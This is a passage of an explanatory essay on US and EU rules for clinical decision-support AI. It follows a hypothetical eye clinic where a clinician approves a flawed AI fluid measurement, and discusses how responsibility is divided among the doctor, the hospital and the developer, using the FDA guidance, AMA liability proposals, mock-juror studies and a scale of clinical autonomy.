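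Software that fails the test remains a device under FDA oversight, which doesn't make it illegal. The agency sometimes chooses not to enforce the device rules. For instance, it intends not to enforce them when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

Software that analyses a scan, a pathology slide or a photograph taken for medical purposes is a device, even if its users can check how it reached its result. The fluid software therefore fails the first criterion, even though Dr Lane can see every outline and check the sum.

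However, a program that suggests next steps from a radiologist's written findings on a mammogram can be exempt, whereas one that reads the mammogram itself can't be. The legal status therefore depends on whether a person or a machine produces the intermediate representation (here, the findings). This distinction is sensible because reading the image is the step where the eye-scan system failed on a new scanner.

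The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. Covington notes that in 2026 the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time-critical".

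In the examples, a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device, while one that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can avoid device enforcement. A tool that predicts heart failure admissions from daily readings is also a device, so a prediction can count as urgent even when there is no emergency.

**Opaque models.** The FDA doesn't exclude AI from the exemption or require a company to publish its model. It wants a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. The software should also show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and identify any data that are missing or corrupted.

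In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and the rest of the patient's record. The decision isn't urgent, and the developers trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, gives too little detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and doesn't show the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

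### Would inspectable features be enough?

In the United States, a clinician's ability to follow the software doesn't settle its status, as some examples show:

| Software | Can a clinician follow it? | Exempt from device rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-fluid outline with a threshold | Outline visible, arithmetic simple | No, it analyses an image |
| Short head-injury formula used in an emergency department | Yes, completely | Probably not, the decision is urgent |
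| Black-box model that lists cholesterol drugs from chart data and shows its inputs, validation and key variables | In part | Possibly |
| The same model showing only its list | No | No |

Inspectable features can help the third kind of program qualify. But the guidance does not specify how faithful the display of key variables has to be. A developer could show SHAP values, as VBridge did, and a doctor could easily mistake the features with the largest SHAP values for causes. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing, which could reveal this mistake if testers looked for it.

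In the EU, inspectable features would support the duties to let people interpret and override outputs, but could not satisfy Article 14 on their own. A clinician who can check every outline still needs to know which scanners the network fails on. The Act also doesn't say whether a leaky feature would comply. A dermatologist who assumes that a leaky value for a blue-white veil measures only the veil is misinterpreting the output, and there is a good argument that the design falls short. Technical standards could settle such details, but delays in preparing them were one reason for the July amendments.

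Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act and the FDA's test for exemption both allow opaque models, provided that users get enough information to judge the output. The EU wants overseers to remain aware of automation bias, while the FDA treats it as a reason to keep regulating software used for urgent decisions. Judging by trials with planted errors, the FDA's approach is more realistic, although regulating a device doesn't give hurried doctors more time.

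Neither regime sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An eye clinic could formally meet the oversight duties while its doctors approved nearly everything the software suggested, and only an audit of the clinic's records would reveal this. Neither Article 12 nor the FDA's test requires software to ask Dr Lane for a reason, so a hospital that wants reasons recorded has to specify this when it buys the system.

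## Who is responsible when a checked decision turns out wrong?

Suppose Dr Lane sees another patient the same week. The network outlines 6 nanolitres of fluid on the scan and misses a second patch of 8 nanolitres. The measured total is under the threshold of 10, so the software classes the disease as stable. Dr Lane looks at the outline for 20 seconds, approves it and postpones the injection. The patient loses vision that the injection would probably have saved.

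An investigator finds three failures, and avoiding any one of them might have prevented the error. The developer knew from its own tests that the network misses more fluid on scanner B, but mentioned this only near the end of a long manual. The hospital never tested the software on scanner B and booked 40 patients for Dr Lane that afternoon. Dr Lane did not scroll to the missed patch, which was visible a few slices away from the one the viewer opened first.

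### Four meanings of "responsible"

| Kind of responsibility | Question in this case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | Anyone who judges the conduct, including those involved |
| Professional accountability | Did Dr Lane meet the standards of the profession? | A licensing board or professional body |
| Civil liability | Who has to compensate the patient? | A court, or insurers who settle |
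| Institutional responsibility | Who has to investigate and prevent the next case? | Managers at the hospital and the developer, under regulators |

The answers can differ. An insurer may pay for a mistake that a licensing board thinks too minor to pursue, and Dr Lane may deserve little blame but still owe the patient an explanation.

Each party also has a defence. The developer disclosed the weakness and left the decision to a doctor. The hospital bought a lawful product and had a specialist check its output. Nobody told Dr Lane about scanner B. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) describe this as the "problem of many hands", in which several organisations contribute to a decision, each under its own authority, and no single body oversees them all. Even where the law is clear, nobody may have been testing scanner B. Agyei uses the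 term "accountability vacuum" for such gaps, where duties are unclear or not carried out.

### The case for holding the physician responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards that license doctors, says the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. In its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, the Federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they still have to interpret the output and justify what they do.

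This rule has the advantage of being simple. The patient knows whom to ask, and the person who has to answer can also stop the decision.

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman made a fuller argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer because a patient's illnesses, circumstances or goals are unusual. Someone has to be accountable for that departure, they say, and a clinician who expects to be held accountable weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. UVA Research News summarises their commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

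The argument works better for choosing treatments than for measuring fluid. If Dr Lane had postponed the injection because the patient dreaded it, Dr Lane would be the right person to explain why. But missing 8 nanolitres was a reading error unrelated to the patient's goals. Parsons and Rodman also write that a clinician's ownership of a decision "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". By that test, a hospital can't create accountability by putting a doctor's name on decisions the doctor has no time to think about.

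### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) uses a related term, "liability sponge", and describes a hypothetical clinic whose physicians become one. The clinic introduces a fast system that outperforms doctors in research. It asks its physicians only to approve or flag the system's suggestions, and since this takes less time than a full assessment, it gives them more patients. Soon they have so little time for each output that most of them accept whatever the system suggests. When a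 patient is harmed, the physicians may take blame that belongs partly to the manufacturer and partly to the hospital that designed the workflow.

Physicians disagree about how to divide responsibility. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review of AI and stress in radiology, cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system. Another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

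Checkable features weaken the crumple-zone objection because they give the reviewer real control. A doctor who sees only a sepsis score can do little more than trust it or ignore it. Dr Lane could compare the outline with the scan and add the missing patch. Checkable features help meet both conditions that Bagave and colleagues name for holding a decision-maker accountable, which are control over the decision and enough understanding of it and its consequences.

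Interpretable features also give the reviewer more to be blamed for. If Dr Lane approves an outline that misses a patch of fluid, the error is Dr Lane's as well as the software's, whereas with a bare score it would be the software's alone. A vendor could even add features to the screen mainly to make somebody sign them off. If a dermatologist has to confirm 22 skin concepts for each photograph, the vendor can later point to 22 confirmations, however quickly the dermatologist made them.

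Whether the extra blame is fair depends on what the reviewer could realistically have done. Looking through all 128 slices for 40 patients would take about 85 minutes at one second per slice. Some blame is fair if Dr Lane had that time and spent it on something else, but the hospital deserves most of it if the clinic allowed only 20 seconds per scan. Scrolling through every slice would not have revealed a threshold that was too high, or a second model that drew the wrong conclusion from a correct outline, so the developer and the hospital are responsible for those errors.

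Testing reviewers with planted errors could supply evidence on this point. Suppose the hospital had run such a test and found that 60% of its ophthalmologists missed similar patches under normal working conditions. The result would help Dr Lane, because the standard in malpractice law is roughly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. It would hurt the hospital if the hospital had kept relying on the check after seeing the result. A hospital may therefore be tempted not to run the test, but it would then struggle to show that its check worked.

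### Proposals for dividing responsibility

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that its main argument is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses typically make the customer cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

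Two weeks later the AMA went further. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that it called for state and federal laws to

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance
- hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

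The third proposal fits Dr Lane's case well if the hospital required the software, because whoever removes a doctor's choice should bear more of the consequences. The weakness of the first proposal is that the developer largely defines the intended use, and could write in the manual that the doctor must inspect every slice. Almost no busy doctor would then be using the product as intended, so the protection would disappear. A workable law would have to take into account whether the instructions were realistic.

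The AMA represents physicians, and the other groups also favour rules that suit their members. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, since hospitals can't easily find flaws in a black box. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the regulator to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

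Bagave and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, distinguish three levels of accountability. At the product level, each party is accountable for what it supplies: the data, the model or the treatment plan. At the process level, each party is accountable for how it did that work, with logs and audits as evidence. They argue that clinicians and the AI team should be jointly accountable at the decision level, because the final choice depends on both. They expect this to reduce scapegoating and get the two groups to talk to each other.

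The first two levels are the most useful for Dr Lane's patient because they cover a weak network, a buried warning and a missing local test, each of which somebody can fix. Joint accountability for the decision is harder to apply. If it means only that everyone is responsible, each party can still wait for the others to act. Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the framework empirically and that it is still unclear how much responsibility the parties can share.

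Joint and several liability, which Giorgetti and colleagues mention, is a partial legal answer. Where it applies, the patient can claim full compensation from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. The patient therefore doesn't have to work out each party's share. But Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the physician may still bear a share out of proportion to their part in the decision.

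### What mock jurors think of disagreeing with an AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's finding affects the blame that a radiologist receives. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

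| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was almost 20 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since a correct warning gives a doctor a reason to look again. But the jurors knew that the AI had been right, whereas a radiologist who overrides a flag doesn't know whether it is correct and may have seen many false alarms from the same software that week.

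In a follow-up, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That share fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the flag. Penn State Health News (2026) reports these figures from the study, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026.

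The second reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The jurors apparently gave the radiologist credit for the effort. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading as legal protection without knowing whether it catches more errors. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall.

Disagreeing with an AI also looked worse in a treatment case. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had run with 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and had either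 followed or rejected the advice of the hospital's AI. Participants rated how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, from 1 to 7. The averages for 1,202 US adults were as follows:

| Dose given | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 whatever the AI had advised. A doctor who rejects standard advice loses both increases. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice loses the first but gains the second, which explains why accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice got similar ratings.

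German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians rated a nonstandard dose about 0.75 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The AI's support made no significant difference to their ratings of a standard dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. But their result also suggests that doctors run a legal risk when they override it, which is a concern for oversight.

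All these participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate with other jurors, hear rival experts or see the scan. In the scenarios described here, the doctor never checked a feature and corrected it with a written reason. A reason such as "shadow of a blood vessel" might persuade jurors that an override was careful, or it might give them a specific mistake to blame the doctor for. Researchers would need another experiment to find out.

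### How a record protects and exposes a doctor

The full decision record would help Dr Lane in some ways by showing the 40 appointments, the software version and the lack of any warning about scanner B. If Dr Lane had spent two minutes on the scan and written down a sensible reason, the record would show that too. Without it, a court might have only the bad outcome and Dr Lane's memory of one scan among many.

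The same record shows that Dr Lane spent 20 seconds on the scan and never opened the slices with the missing fluid. It may also preserve the AI's false alarms. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which adds to radiologists' stress. If a radiologist correctly dismisses ten marks and wrongly dismisses an eleventh, the stored findings make that error easy to trace.

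This could discourage overrides, especially if the software asks for a reason only when the doctor disagrees. An approval then takes one click and leaves little to criticise, while an override leaves a signed statement that may prove wrong. Doctors might also order extra tests for every flag, since an unnecessary scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Both reactions are plausible, but the juror experiments measured jurors' opinions, not doctors' behaviour.

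Keeping fewer records would be a poor remedy, because it would also remove evidence against the hospital and the developer. The software could instead prompt doctors for a short reason for some approvals as well, particularly when its runs give different results. The record could include the model's error rates on the hospital's patients, since participants in Bernstein's study were more lenient towards radiologists when they knew such rates. Managers could also reserve discipline for reckless overrides, though doctors would need to see this happen before they believed it.

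### Where case-by-case approval ends

Dr Lane at least had a chance to stop the decision. As software begins to act by itself, there may be no such person. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. The examples in the last column apply it to the invented eye clinic:

| Level | Name | What the software might do |
|---|---|---|
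| A0 | Informational support | Display the scan and earlier measurements |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggest that the disease is stable |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an order to postpone the injection and send it once Dr Lane approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Postpone injections itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run the patient's treatment over time and adjust its approach |

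A2 is the last level at which a human authorises each case. The levels apply to a particular action in a particular workflow, so one program can be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for booking appointments. Utah's acne pilot appears to move from A2 to A3 after its first 100 patients, when physicians start reviewing prescriptions that the AI has already issued.

At A2, the approval has to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Dr Lane's click was explicit and specific, but it was hardly informed, because it came after 20 seconds and without the warning about scanner B. A workflow labelled A2 can therefore be close to A3 in practice, with a doctor still taking the blame for each decision. If the hospital openly called it A3, the hospital would have to defend its choice to delegate the decisions.

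Under Liu and Liu's proposal, a hospital would record what the software may do and under which conditions, and link that permission to evidence from its own setting. It would withdraw the permission if the conditions no longer held. The AMA takes a similar view in a separate framework for AI agents, which Bruce summarises as requiring evidence before AI is given clinical authority. Liu and Liu do not treat higher autonomy as a goal, and say that level A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. Nobody has yet shown that different assessors would place the same workflow at the same level.

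### What have courts settled?

In both the United States and Germany, a patient suing for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The EU's AI Act doesn't replace such rules. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that it regulates safety before harm occurs and affects liability only indirectly, for instance by giving a physician the role of overseer.

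Few court rulings address the developer's share of responsibility. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts reason the same way, a developer could protect itself with a contract clause that the treating doctor may never have read. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

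Hilbert also lists questions that accountability still depends on: how to divide responsibility when several parties build a system, how to prove fault inside an opaque model, and what to do about damage that appears only after deployment. In Dr Lane's case, a saved outline would make it easier to prove fault, because an expert could see that the network had missed the fluid without needing to understand why. The expert would still have to establish whether a careful developer would have fixed the problem or warned about it more prominently.

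None of these sources cites a ruling on whether a doctor is negligent for approving a wrong feature visible on the screen. The patient's lawyer would probably sue the developer, the hospital and Dr Lane together, and ask early for the log, the manual and the appointment list.
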